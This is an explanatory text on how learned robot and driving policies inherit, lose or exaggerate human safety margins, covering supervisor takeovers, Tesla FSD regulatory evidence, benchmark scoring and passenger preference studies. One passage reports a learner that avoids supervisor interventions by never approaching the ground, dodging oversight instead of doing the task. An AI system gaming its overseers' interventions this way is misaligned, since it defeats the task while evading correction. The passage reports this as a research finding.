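For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. So evidence about the boundary becomes scarcer as the learner improves, and the supervisor has to stay alert for rarer events.

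### A risk threshold from takeovers

Kelly and colleagues used takeovers to estimate when a driving policy was in a situation it couldn't handle. The policy consisted of several neural networks trained on the same data. The researchers measured its "doubt" by how much the networks' outputs differed, and recorded the doubt at every takeover. They set the risk threshold at the average of the last quarter of these doubt values, because the policy was closer to its final version during later takeovers. With 40 takeovers, for example, the threshold would be the average doubt at the last ten.

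The task was to weave between stationary cars, spaced about 30 m apart, on a two-lane road. After initial training on 10,000 recorded actions, the policy went through five rounds of supervised driving, most of which added another 2,000 actions. The researchers then started the finished policy in simulated situations on either side of the threshold.

| Starting situation | Collisions per km | Road departures per km |
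|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 |

The takeovers thus identified situations that were more dangerous for this policy. In another test, on 40 random obstacle arrangements, the threshold separated open road from obstacles and off-road areas nearly as well as any threshold could. Raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas look safe, and lowering it made safe areas look dangerous.

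This sensitivity makes the choice of supervisor important. If doubt rises as the car approaches trouble, a nervous supervisor will take over while doubt is still low, which shrinks the area that counts as safe. Using only the last quarter of takeovers may introduce another bias, because by then the supervisor may have come to trust the policy and react later. The researchers also warn that the method does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

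The measure of doubt can contain its own safety margin. It builds on *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which assumes that experts keep away from danger, so unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous. If a cautious operator never brings the arm within 0.9 m of a colleague, every closer distance will be unfamiliar and will tend to raise the policy's doubt, including the safe distances between 0.5 m and 0.9 m. The supervisor's threshold then adds further caution to the demonstrator's.

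### Takeovers for reasons other than danger

People also take over out of impatience. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs. The supervisors tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, but the quality of its current action hardly distinguished moments of takeover from other moments.

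The researchers built a model that predicted takeovers from recent progress. On data not used in training, it identified 61% of the intervention moments, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were actual interventions. Random guessing at the true overall intervention rate would have scored about 8% on both measures. Progress therefore explains part of people's timing, but much of it remains unexplained. The participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and the simulated tasks put nobody at risk, so safety may matter more to supervisors elsewhere.

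A learner could widen its safety margin if it mistakes a supervisor's impatience for fear. Suppose the arm hesitates in front of a narrow gap it could safely pass through, and the supervisor takes over to save time. A learner that treats every takeover as a sign of danger will avoid the gap in future, although the supervisor wanted it to go through faster.

The corrections were not a reliable guide to good behaviour either. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the task would take after each human action, relative to the best available action. The average ratio was 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations and 3.16 for actions during takeovers. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the person stepped in. A policy that copies corrections may therefore waste even more time than one that copies demonstrations.

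A learner that tries only to avoid takeovers has a further incentive to be too cautious. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a spacecraft landing under a supervisor that stepped in only if the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground altogether. The researchers' own method also penalises the learner for departing from an earlier policy π₀. It maximises

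$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here φ is the probability of a takeover in situation s after action a, D_KL measures how much the new policy π differs from the earlier one, ω sets the weight of that difference, and γ reduces the weight of later events. This learner landed successfully. It also performed better than RLIF when the supervisor reacted late or stepped in at random, which suggests that a supervisor's occasional distraction does less damage if the learner has another source of information about the task.

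That other source is often a policy cloned from demonstrations, so the learner still inherits the demonstrators' margins through π₀. A strict supervisor can also push the learner away from what the demonstrators did. When Pronovost and colleagues made the supervisor object to some of the expert's own behaviour, the learner found ways of doing the task that neither the expert nor the earlier policy had used. All of their supervisors were computer programs, so these results show the effects of strictness and delay, but not how common either is among people.

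### Three operators and their thresholds

The operator study in *I3L* compares three people with different amounts of teleoperation experience as they supervised a robot arm that was learning to hang a mug on a rack. Each completed three rounds of 25 attempts, and the researchers retrained the policy between rounds. The table gives the share of time under human control, counting all attempts up to that point.

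| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 | Implied average for rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | about 10% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | about 13% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | about 14% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes the rounds were equally long. Because the published figures are cumulative, they understate how much the later rounds differed from the first. In round 1, operator B controlled the robot for twice as long as the others, but in later rounds B controlled it for less time than operator C.

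The study shows that the need for human control fell for all three operators, despite their different experience. The most likely reason is that the policy improved. In the main experiment, which used four rounds of corrections, success on the same task rose from 24% to 92%. The operators may also have intervened less because they grew more tolerant.

We can infer little from the figures about each operator's threshold for taking over. Operator B may have taken over earlier, taken over more often for the same reasons, or needed longer to complete each correction. After round 1, each operator was presumably supervising a policy shaped by their own corrections, so the three were no longer reacting to the same behaviour. And with one person at each level of experience, we cannot separate the effect of experience from that of temperament.

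To measure personal thresholds directly, an experimenter could show every operator the same recorded approaches to an obstacle, several times each, and note the distance at which they tried to take over. If one person's distances varied by 5 cm and the averages for different people varied by 30 cm, the operators would have substantially different thresholds. Three people would be enough to show that such differences exist, but not to estimate how widely thresholds vary among supervisors in general.

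### Correcting each person's labels

*MIND MELD*, by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, used shared recordings of this kind to correct for individual habits. Participants watched a simulated car drive and turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done. Some turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and some responded too late or too early.

The method learns these habits from calibration tasks in which the right answer is known.

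1. A group of people labels the same set of prearranged drives.
2. A path planner finds a good route to the goal from each point, and a controller calculates the steering angle that would follow it. This angle, o, counts as the right answer.
3. A neural network learns to predict the difference between o and each person's label, a. It describes each person's style with a short list of numbers.
4. A new person completes the calibration drives, and the system estimates that person's numbers while keeping the rest of the network fixed.
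5. On a new task, the system adds the predicted difference to each of the person's labels:

$$\text{corrected label} = a + \hat d, \qquad \text{where } \hat d \text{ estimates } o - a$$

If someone typically turns the wheel 90° when 60° would be right, the correction is −30°.

The researchers trained the network on 76 people and tested it on 42 others, whose calibration labels it improved by 37.6%. These participants then taught a car to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Cars trained on corrected labels reached the goal 2.1 times as often as cars trained with DAgger, a standard method that used the labels as given. The advantage tended to be larger for people who responded later, which supports the idea that the method was correcting their delay.

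Participants gave steering advice continuously, so the method does not address when a supervisor takes over. Schrum and colleagues suggest combining it with methods such as HG-DAgger that let people choose when to intervene. Their method also assumes that a person's style stays constant, although they expect it to change over longer periods. Someone who calibrates in the morning and supervises until evening may slow down, so the engineer would need to repeat the calibration.

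The more restrictive assumption is that a right answer exists. An observer cannot separate a person's bias from their aims by behaviour alone, so the calibration tasks supply the aim. The assumption is reasonable for steering towards a visible goal, because a planner can check that its route is short and avoids the obstacles. Reaction delay also has a clear standard, since an engineer can measure the time between an event and the response. But a planner that looks for short routes leaves only as much clearance as its designer specifies.

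Suppose an engineer applied the same idea to clearance. One supervisor wants the arm to stay 1.2 m from a colleague and another wants 0.8 m.

| Planner's setting | Correction for the first supervisor | Correction for the second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | −0.7 m | −0.3 m |
| 1.0 m | −0.2 m | +0.2 m |

The system treats both supervisors as too cautious at the lower setting and the second as too bold at the higher one. The 0.4 m difference between the supervisors is the same in both rows, so calibration can measure how people differ and bring their labels to a common standard. It cannot test that standard, so the engineer would have to establish the right distance separately. If the colleague values the extra distance, a planner set to 0.5 m would remove a margin the robot was supposed to provide, and the change would count as an improvement in the labels.

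## Road evidence from systems trained on human driving

A car company can record far more demonstrators than a robotics laboratory can, and its cars drive in real traffic. Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 submission to European regulators, reports more than 10.5 billion km driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This system steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches the road and stays responsible. Recent versions learned largely from recordings of human driving, so their driving record could show which human safety margins a system keeps when it learns this way. But engineers also program some of the car's behaviour directly, and this can look exactly like behaviour copied from people.

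### A rolling stop by design

In February 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in the United States to switch off a function that let them roll through stop signs. A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less and the car detected no moving road users nearby.

Engineers programmed Tesla's FSD prototype to make rolling stops under certain conditions. The car did not learn the habit from human drivers, though many of them do the same at empty junctions. Brad Templeton (2022), in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, calls the rolling stop the only deliberate one of the prototype's many illegal manoeuvres.

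Templeton also argues that the rolling stop was safe because a car at that speed can stop in 1.1 feet (34 cm). That figure assumes very hard braking and no reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the distance is about 1 m. This is still short, but it helps only if the car detects the cyclist or child. If a full stop at an empty junction adds no physical safety, it is excess caution in that sense, but the law still requires it, so it is part of the specification for a car on public roads.

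### Learning from drivers who rarely stop

In version 12 of its driving software, Tesla replaced most of the hand-written rules with a neural network. Elon Musk demonstrated this version in August 2023, and InsideEVs reports that the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. During the drive, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that, according to the company's data, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs.

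Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk gives a compatible figure, that more than 95% of drivers creep through stop signs. Visconti, summarising Isaacson's account, adds that a US safety agency was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy such habits. Neither percentage comes with a definition of a stop, which matters because a sensor that counts a stop only when the wheels are completely still will record fewer stops than a roadside observer.

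Isaacson also reports that Tesla chose its training data by having people grade clips from customers' cars, and that Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do. This selects for good driving in general, but it changes what the network learns about stop signs only if the graders mark down rolling stops.

Suppose that 1,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign include five full stops and the rest are rolling stops. If the graders treat both kinds alike, full stops make up 0.5% of the training data. If they keep every full stop and one in ten rolling stops, the share rises to 4.8%. To make full stops half of the data without discarding any recordings, engineers would have to count each one 199 times. A network trained on the unadjusted recordings would learn to roll through, so one that reliably stops does so because someone selected recordings, weighted them or added a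 rule.

In Tesla's tests in six European cities, the system passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests, the second-lowest rate among 24 kinds of road element. It passed 99.7% of tests at pedestrian crossings. A test counted as failed if the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or to prevent a traffic violation. Rolling stops learned from human drivers could explain some of the stop-sign failures, but so could signs that the cameras missed. The pass rate also depends on the safety driver, because a slow roll counts as a pass if the driver doesn't take over.

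### Three routes to speeding

The submission describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla says safe following distances emerge from this learning. Some of the demonstrators are trained operators, who have driven about 2 million miles (3.1 million km) in Europe to collect what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data.

Tesla uses the same argument to ask for exemptions from European rules, which it considers too rigid for this kind of system. One of the five exemptions would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

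Human speeding can affect such a car in three ways. The network can learn it from recordings. A function called Contextual Max Speed can raise the car's maximum speed to suit the traffic around it, which copies the people on the road at that moment. And the driver can choose a Speed Offset, a margin above the limit. According to release notes quoted by The Autopian, American versions also base their speed on a combination of the driver's chosen profile, the speed limit and surrounding traffic. Someone who measures only the car's speed cannot tell how much of the speeding came from the training data.

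Tesla supports its request with 708 randomly selected samples from its European engineering fleet. In every sample, the car was already above the detected speed limit and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. Tesla then excluded low-speed cases, which left 680. The car was faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in 12 of these, and it was never faster than the fastest surrounding vehicle.

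Tesla's comparison shows that the car seldom drove faster than the surrounding traffic when it was speeding. Because of how the samples were selected, it doesn't show how often the car speeds or what it does on an empty road. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected speed limits, but a sample could qualify without containing a wrong limit. If everyone was doing 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, a car that matched their speed would count as a success. The comparison treats human drivers' speed as the standard the car should meet, which the regulators dispute.

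### How European regulators responded

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved FSD in April 2026. Traficom (2026), the Finnish regulator, takes a positive view of the system overall but questions the offset, which then allowed speeds up to 50% above the detected limit. Tesla argued that without the offset, the car might misread a limit and drive too slowly, or disrupt faster traffic by keeping strictly to the limit. Traficom replies that the offset also permits intentional speeding. Because speeding is very common in Finland, the agency expects it could become very common with the system too.

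The Swedish Transport Administration went further and recommended a vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) also reports that officials in Denmark and Estonia took the opposite view, stressing that the driver remains responsible. In September the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked regulators to reject both speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

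*Tesla FSD* (Machnig, 2026), a Belgian study, bears directly on Tesla's first reason. It reports that the system recognised 30 km/h zones but often drove at 44 km/h in them, so a misread sign cannot explain the speed. The offset setting may be responsible, since a 50% offset would allow 45 km/h, but a network trained on drivers who ignore such zones might also drive at that speed. With a 0.2-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 15 m to stop from 44 km/h and 7.5 m from 30 km/h.

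Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved cutting the maximum offset from 50% to 10% in November. On a 50 km/h road, this lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. Jakobi (2026) adds in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the offset now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Tesla also renamed the system in Europe from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving.

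A limit of this kind works regardless of what the network has learned, so regulators did not need to establish where the speeding came from, and Tesla did not need to find the drivers it was learned from and remove them from the training data. This approach is harder to apply to following distance because the right gap depends on speed, weather and the vehicle ahead, whereas a speed limit is a single number.

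By 2 December 2026, twelve EU states had recognised the Dutch approval, and the European Commission still wanted further safety changes. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the EU vote. EU approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

### What collision statistics can attribute to imitation

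Tesla reports that cars using FSD in North America had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The company compared roads of the same class but could not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It describes the results as associations, not proof of cause.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose easy trips produce 0.05 major collisions per million miles and hard trips produce 0.30, whether the system or a person is driving. If 90% of the system's miles are on easy trips, compared with half of the miles people drive themselves, the system's rate will be 0.075 and theirs 0.175. The system will appear 57% safer even though it has no effect on safety.

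The result also depends on what FSD is compared with. The table compares major collisions per million miles for FSD in North America with the rate for European customers who drove Teslas manually with active safety features in 2025. A ratio below 1 means FSD had the lower rate.

| Type of road | FSD, North America | By hand, Europe | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.117 | 1.00 (0.83–1.21) |
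| Arterial roads | 0.144 | 0.252 | 0.57 (0.39–0.84) |
| Urban collector roads | 0.383 | 0.454 | 0.84 (0.72–1.00) |
| Local access roads | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.96 (0.72–1.29) |

The advantage is clear on arterial roads, small on urban collectors and absent or uncertain elsewhere. European and American roads differ, so this comparison is no better controlled than the first. According to Electrek (2026), RDW says the European version of the software also "differs substantially" from the American one.

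Tesla's own fleet in Europe had no collisions in about 994,000 miles of FSD testing. European customers driving manually would have about 0.8 minor collisions on average over the same distance and mix of roads, so a system with their collision rate would have none about 45% of the time. The trained operators also had no collisions in their 2 million miles of manual driving. The record therefore cannot show whether the network is safer or less safe than the people it learned from.

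*自动驾驶可以超速？* ("Can automated driving exceed the speed limit?") (Zhou Shengming, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which outside researchers said Tesla's comparisons may exaggerate its safety advantage. RDW replied that it had relied on its own tests and analysis. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and a comparison of European test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system. The authority concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, and credited its strict driver monitoring.

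RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any relevant incident. At the rate for manual driving in Europe, we would expect three or four major collisions over that distance. No major collisions would be encouraging, but RDW's explanation does not define "relevant incident".

All of these figures reflect the combined effect of the network, the emergency brakes, the driver monitoring and the person who takes over. Some of Tesla's other measures are closer to driving style. Compared with people driving by hand, FSD triggered automatic emergency braking 74–84% less often and produced 83–95% fewer harsh accelerations. The network may leave more room than people do, but cars on easier trips would also brake less, and a network can smooth out its demonstrators' jerky movements without changing the distances they keep, as the flight-simulator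 autopilots did.

To isolate the effect of imitation, an engineer could train two networks on drivers who keep different headways, then run both in the same cars, on the same roads and with the same supervisors. If the cars' headways differed in the same way, the cars would have inherited the difference from the drivers. Part of that difference would reflect the drivers' braking skill, which the cars do not share.

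### Red lights and opposing lanes

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In most reports, the car either drove into a junction against a red light or entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

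Red-light violations are less likely than rolling stops to be copies of common human habits. At least some of the cars that crashed after running a red light had first come to a complete stop. Human drivers seldom stop at a red light and then set off into cross traffic, so a network that copied typical behaviour would rarely do it.

A network might do it if it had learned the wrong cue for starting, such as movement in the next lane, but this is a guess, because NHTSA's opening document does not discuss the training data. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the place misled the system. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

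The counts cannot give a violation rate either, because they depend on who reports incidents and the document does not give the distance driven. NHTSA's main concern is whether drivers have time to respond. Some cars reportedly changed into an opposing lane with little warning, and a driver cannot correct an error that is over before they react.

NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) on 3 December 2025, when the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. By then the regulator had 62 complaints, 14 reports under its crash-reporting order and four media reports. It asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

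### Cars that stay stopped

A learner can also become too cautious even if its demonstrator was not too cautious. In 2019 Codevilla, Santana and colleagues described an "inertia problem" in driving policies trained by behaviour cloning in a simulator. Some policies stopped, for example at a red light, and failed to start again. A stationary car in the recordings almost always stayed stationary in the next frame, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating.

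Suppose each driver waits 30 seconds at a light and the computer records 10 frames per second. Of the 300 stationary frames in each recording, only the last is followed by a start. A policy whose only input is its own speed would wait forever if it always chose the most likely action. If it instead sampled actions in proportion to their frequency in the data, it would start after 30 seconds on average, whether the light was red or green. This would happen even though every driver waited exactly the right amount of time and started without hesitating.

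Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to rely on what the camera showed. Engineers at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had already tried a different remedy in their 2018 system ChauffeurNet. They hid the car's past movement from the network in half of the training examples, so it could not simply extend that movement.

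TransFuser, a later research system, used a cruder fix. A hand-written rule made the simulated car creep forward if it had not moved for about 55 seconds, which is longer than a normal wait at a red light. The rule gets the car moving again but doesn't correct what the network wrongly learned. It also needs a separate check for obstacles, because one may be the reason the car stopped.

### Waymo's more assertive taxis

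Waymo's cars had a reputation for extreme politeness until the company made them more assertive in 2025. Its managers said passive driving disrupted other traffic and the change was necessary to operate at scale in busy parts of San Francisco. On this view, some of the cars' earlier safety margin was excess caution.

Several incidents followed. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn. In October, NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and in December the company recalled its software to correct this. Only the timing of these incidents suggests that Waymo removed too much caution. A car that fails to recognise what a school bus's signals require will pass the bus even if it drives cautiously elsewhere.

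It is also unclear from these events how much of the earlier caution came from human drivers. Waymo has trained policies on human recordings since at least 2018, but its engineers could also have produced timid driving by setting wide buffers or heavy penalties for risk, and someone watching the cars could not tell the difference. Waymo's ability to change the style doesn't show which cause was responsible, because a company can retrain a network as well as adjust a setting.

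### Training beyond human recordings

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can change a safety margin without better demonstrators. Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo combined it with imitation in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban human driving, then added a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult situations, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38%.

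The reward therefore matters most near a collision, where recordings are scarce. In ordinary traffic, almost nothing goes wrong, so the reward does little to move the policy away from the gap human drivers leave, and the policy could keep a driver's unnecessary extra second.

Self-play can train a driving policy without recordings of human driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, describes a policy trained by having copies of it drive among each other for 1.6 billion simulated km. The policy outperformed earlier systems on several driving benchmarks without training on human data. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. The researchers varied the rewards between simulated drivers, so the same policy could drive in different styles.

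A policy trained in simulation to maximise a reward does not inherit human reaction times or tiredness. Its margins depend on the simulated car's abilities and on how heavily the designers penalise collisions, discomfort and delay. If the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, the policy will leave too short a gap. It also loses any information in recordings of human driving about the distances people find comfortable, unless the designers add this to the reward.

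In *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated drivers by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from people. The drivers reached their goals in 93% of cases and stayed close to human driving, though they still collided in 3%. A heavier penalty would make them drive more like people, but would also preserve more of people's excess caution.

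### Benchmarks that excuse human violations

Researchers choose between these methods partly by benchmark scores, and some benchmarks contain their own rule about copying people. NAVSIM, which replays scenes from real driving, introduced one in its second version in 2025. For each safety or traffic measure m, where 0 is a violation, it uses

$$\text{score}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the human driver scored } 0 \\ \text{the policy's own score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

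The policy gets full marks on any measure that the human driver failed in the same scene, because the human's violation suggests that the rule did not suit that scene. For example, a driver may cross into the opposing lane to get round a parked lorry, and a benchmark that punished every crossing would favour a car that waited behind the lorry indefinitely.

However, the formula also removes the penalty for violations that had no such justification. If the human follows too closely in 20 of 100 scenes, a policy that copies the human exactly will follow too closely in the same 20 and score 100%. A policy that follows too closely in only five scenes, all among the 80 where the human kept a safe distance, will score 95%, even though it commits a quarter as many violations. A developer who chose by score would pick the policy that had inherited the human's short following distances.

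## Passenger preferences and legal standards for careful driving

Recordings of human driving show which safety margins people keep, but not which ones an automated car should reproduce. Asking passengers how they want to be driven could settle part of this question, and so could the regulations that define the kind of driver an automated car has to match.

### Riding with your own driving style

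One way to personalise a self-driving car is to train it on its owner's driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would like a car that drove as they do. Fifteen students drove 9.6 miles (15 km) in a simulator, through 14 traffic situations. In a later session they were passengers while the simulated car repeated some of these situations in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

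None of the participants knew that their own driving style was among the four. The researchers randomised the order and changed the scenery. They also smoothed the car's sideways movements, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from the simulator's awkward brakes and steering. The smoothing did not change the distances to other cars.

Participants rated each style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. To measure how defensive a style really was, the researchers took between two and five features of each task, such as time headway or speed in a turn, and calculated

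$$\text{defensiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

Here z is a feature's value relative to the whole group, with higher values for more defensive driving, and n is the number of features.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the participants' own, but the effect depended on the task.

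| Task | Aggressive car's score | Defensive car's score | Preferred style compared with own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change lanes behind a slowing car, then merge back | −0.77 | −0.22 | More aggressive on average, not significant |
| 2. The same with fast traffic approaching, then merge into a steady stream | −0.89 | 1.33 | More defensive, significant |
| 3. Stop at a light, then turn left on green | −1.82 | 0.77 | More defensive, significant |
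| 4. Turn right on green | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

The first task was a poor test because participants who wanted more room than they had left themselves had few options. A score of zero is roughly the participants' average, so even the "defensive" car left less room than a typical participant had. Still, three participants thought their own lane changes in this task were too cautious. One of them, who didn't know the car was driving in their own style, said it "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

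On each task, 80–93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness of their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with that of their perceived style. But they were poor at recognising their own driving. Between 46% and 67% picked the wrong style as their own, a little better than the 75% expected from guessing among four styles, and the correlation between perceived and actual defensiveness was only 0.40.

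Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so some may have liked a style first and then assumed it was theirs. Asking one group only about similarity and another only about preference would help distinguish the two explanations.

The sample is small and young, with 12 of the 15 participants aged 18–24. The statistical test appears to treat about 60 answers from these 15 people as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The simulator didn't move, so passengers could not feel the braking. Nobody was in danger, which may have made people drive more boldly than they would on a road. Participants could choose only from the styles offered, so the experiment doesn't show how much room they would ideally have liked.

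If the main result holds, an owner's recorded driving can leave smaller margins than the owner wants as a passenger, even when those margins are wide enough to prevent collisions. This is probably because passengers, unlike drivers, do not know when the car is about to brake.

### Surveys, simulators and real cars

*Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) reports on a Florida Atlantic University survey that asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted it to drive like them, but less aggressively. Among people who trusted the technology at least somewhat, the two sets of answers did not differ significantly.

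The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which the simulator experiment suggests are unreliable. A car built to match someone's description could therefore drive quite differently from that person. The two studies also disagree slightly, since most survey respondents wanted a car that drove more gently than they thought they did, while most simulator passengers chose the style they thought was their own.

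*Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study of cars that adapt their style, also found that trust correlated with people's preferences, as did the traffic situation, how aggressively the car drove and whether the person pressed the brake. If trust grows with experience, a gap that reassures someone on their first ride may seem excessive after many rides.

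Passengers can also set a driving style directly. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke had 14 people drive a simulator and then adjust its automated driving through a graphical display. Participants made the automated driving slower and smoother than their own, with longer following distances and a more central lane position. This evidence is useful because they were not limited to a few ready-made styles.

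Passengers can prefer caution without wanting a machine-like car. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* compared two human-like styles with a machine-like one in a moving simulator. Of the two human-like styles, people found the defensive one more comfortable, especially on difficult roads, although thrill-seekers found the aggressive one more natural. Peng's doctoral thesis suggests that matching a person's usual speed could make the ride more comfortable, but that copying their jerky steering could make it less so.

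Results from experiments in real cars are less uniform. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, recorded 42 people driving on a German motorway and later drove them along the same route in a defensive automated car. Defensive to moderate drivers found the ride significantly more comfortable than more aggressive drivers did, though both groups felt equally safe. This favours matching the car's style to the person's, but everyone experienced the same automated style, so the experiment cannot show whether the aggressive drivers would have been happier in an aggressive car.

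Vasile and colleagues also review earlier studies, whose findings conflict on which driving style people prefer. In some, both defensive and aggressive drivers preferred a car that drove defensively, while in one, people preferred their own style. In another, both older and younger participants preferred a younger driver's style. An older person's recorded driving may include extra time for slower reactions, and that person may not want a car to leave the same margin.

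Preferences also change with the situation. Carlowitz, Madigan, Goodridge and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, drove 41 people round a test track in an automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². Passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates, but accepted the hardest one when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. At a blind junction, the braking rate affected their comfort more than whether another vehicle was approaching. An automated car should therefore adjust its braking rate to the situation instead of using a single average.

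Most of these samples are unlike the general public. All 42 participants in the motorway study, for example, worked for Mercedes-Benz. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) ran field studies with 144 people in real traffic. In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, they criticise earlier research for relying on technology enthusiasts and studying drivers instead of passengers. People who distrust automated cars may want even wider margins than these samples suggest.

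### People outside the car

A passenger's comfort can conflict with a pedestrian's safety. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 39 m to stop if it brakes at 2.5 m/s² and 28 m at 3.5 m/s², ignoring reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, a car braking at the gentler rate will hit them. The passengers on the test track accepted harder braking in such cases, but a pedestrian's safety should not depend on what passengers will tolerate.

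Extra caution can also delay other drivers. If every car keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds, a lane can carry 2,400 cars an hour. If passengers who want more reassurance persuade manufacturers to raise the headway to 2.5 seconds, the lane can carry only 1,440.

Other drivers also have to predict what the car will do. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), 13 people encountered an automated car at a merge. One said it "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another complained of abrupt changes in speed. They responded to the car differently, with seven saying they reacted more conservatively and five saying they took the initiative.

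Passengers' preferences are a good reason for a car to leave more room or drive more gently when doing so puts little burden on others. They cannot justify less protection for people outside the car, who have no say in its settings, so someone other than the passengers has to set the minimum level of protection.

### Two model drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a motorway without constant supervision. It measures these systems against a "competent and careful" human driver and describes two computer models of this driver, which approval authorities can use as guidance. If a model avoids a simulated crash, the crash counts as preventable and the system is expected to avoid it too.

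When another car cuts in, the first model responds in four steps.

1. It notices the other car once that car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the current closing speed.
4. It reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) in 0.6 seconds.

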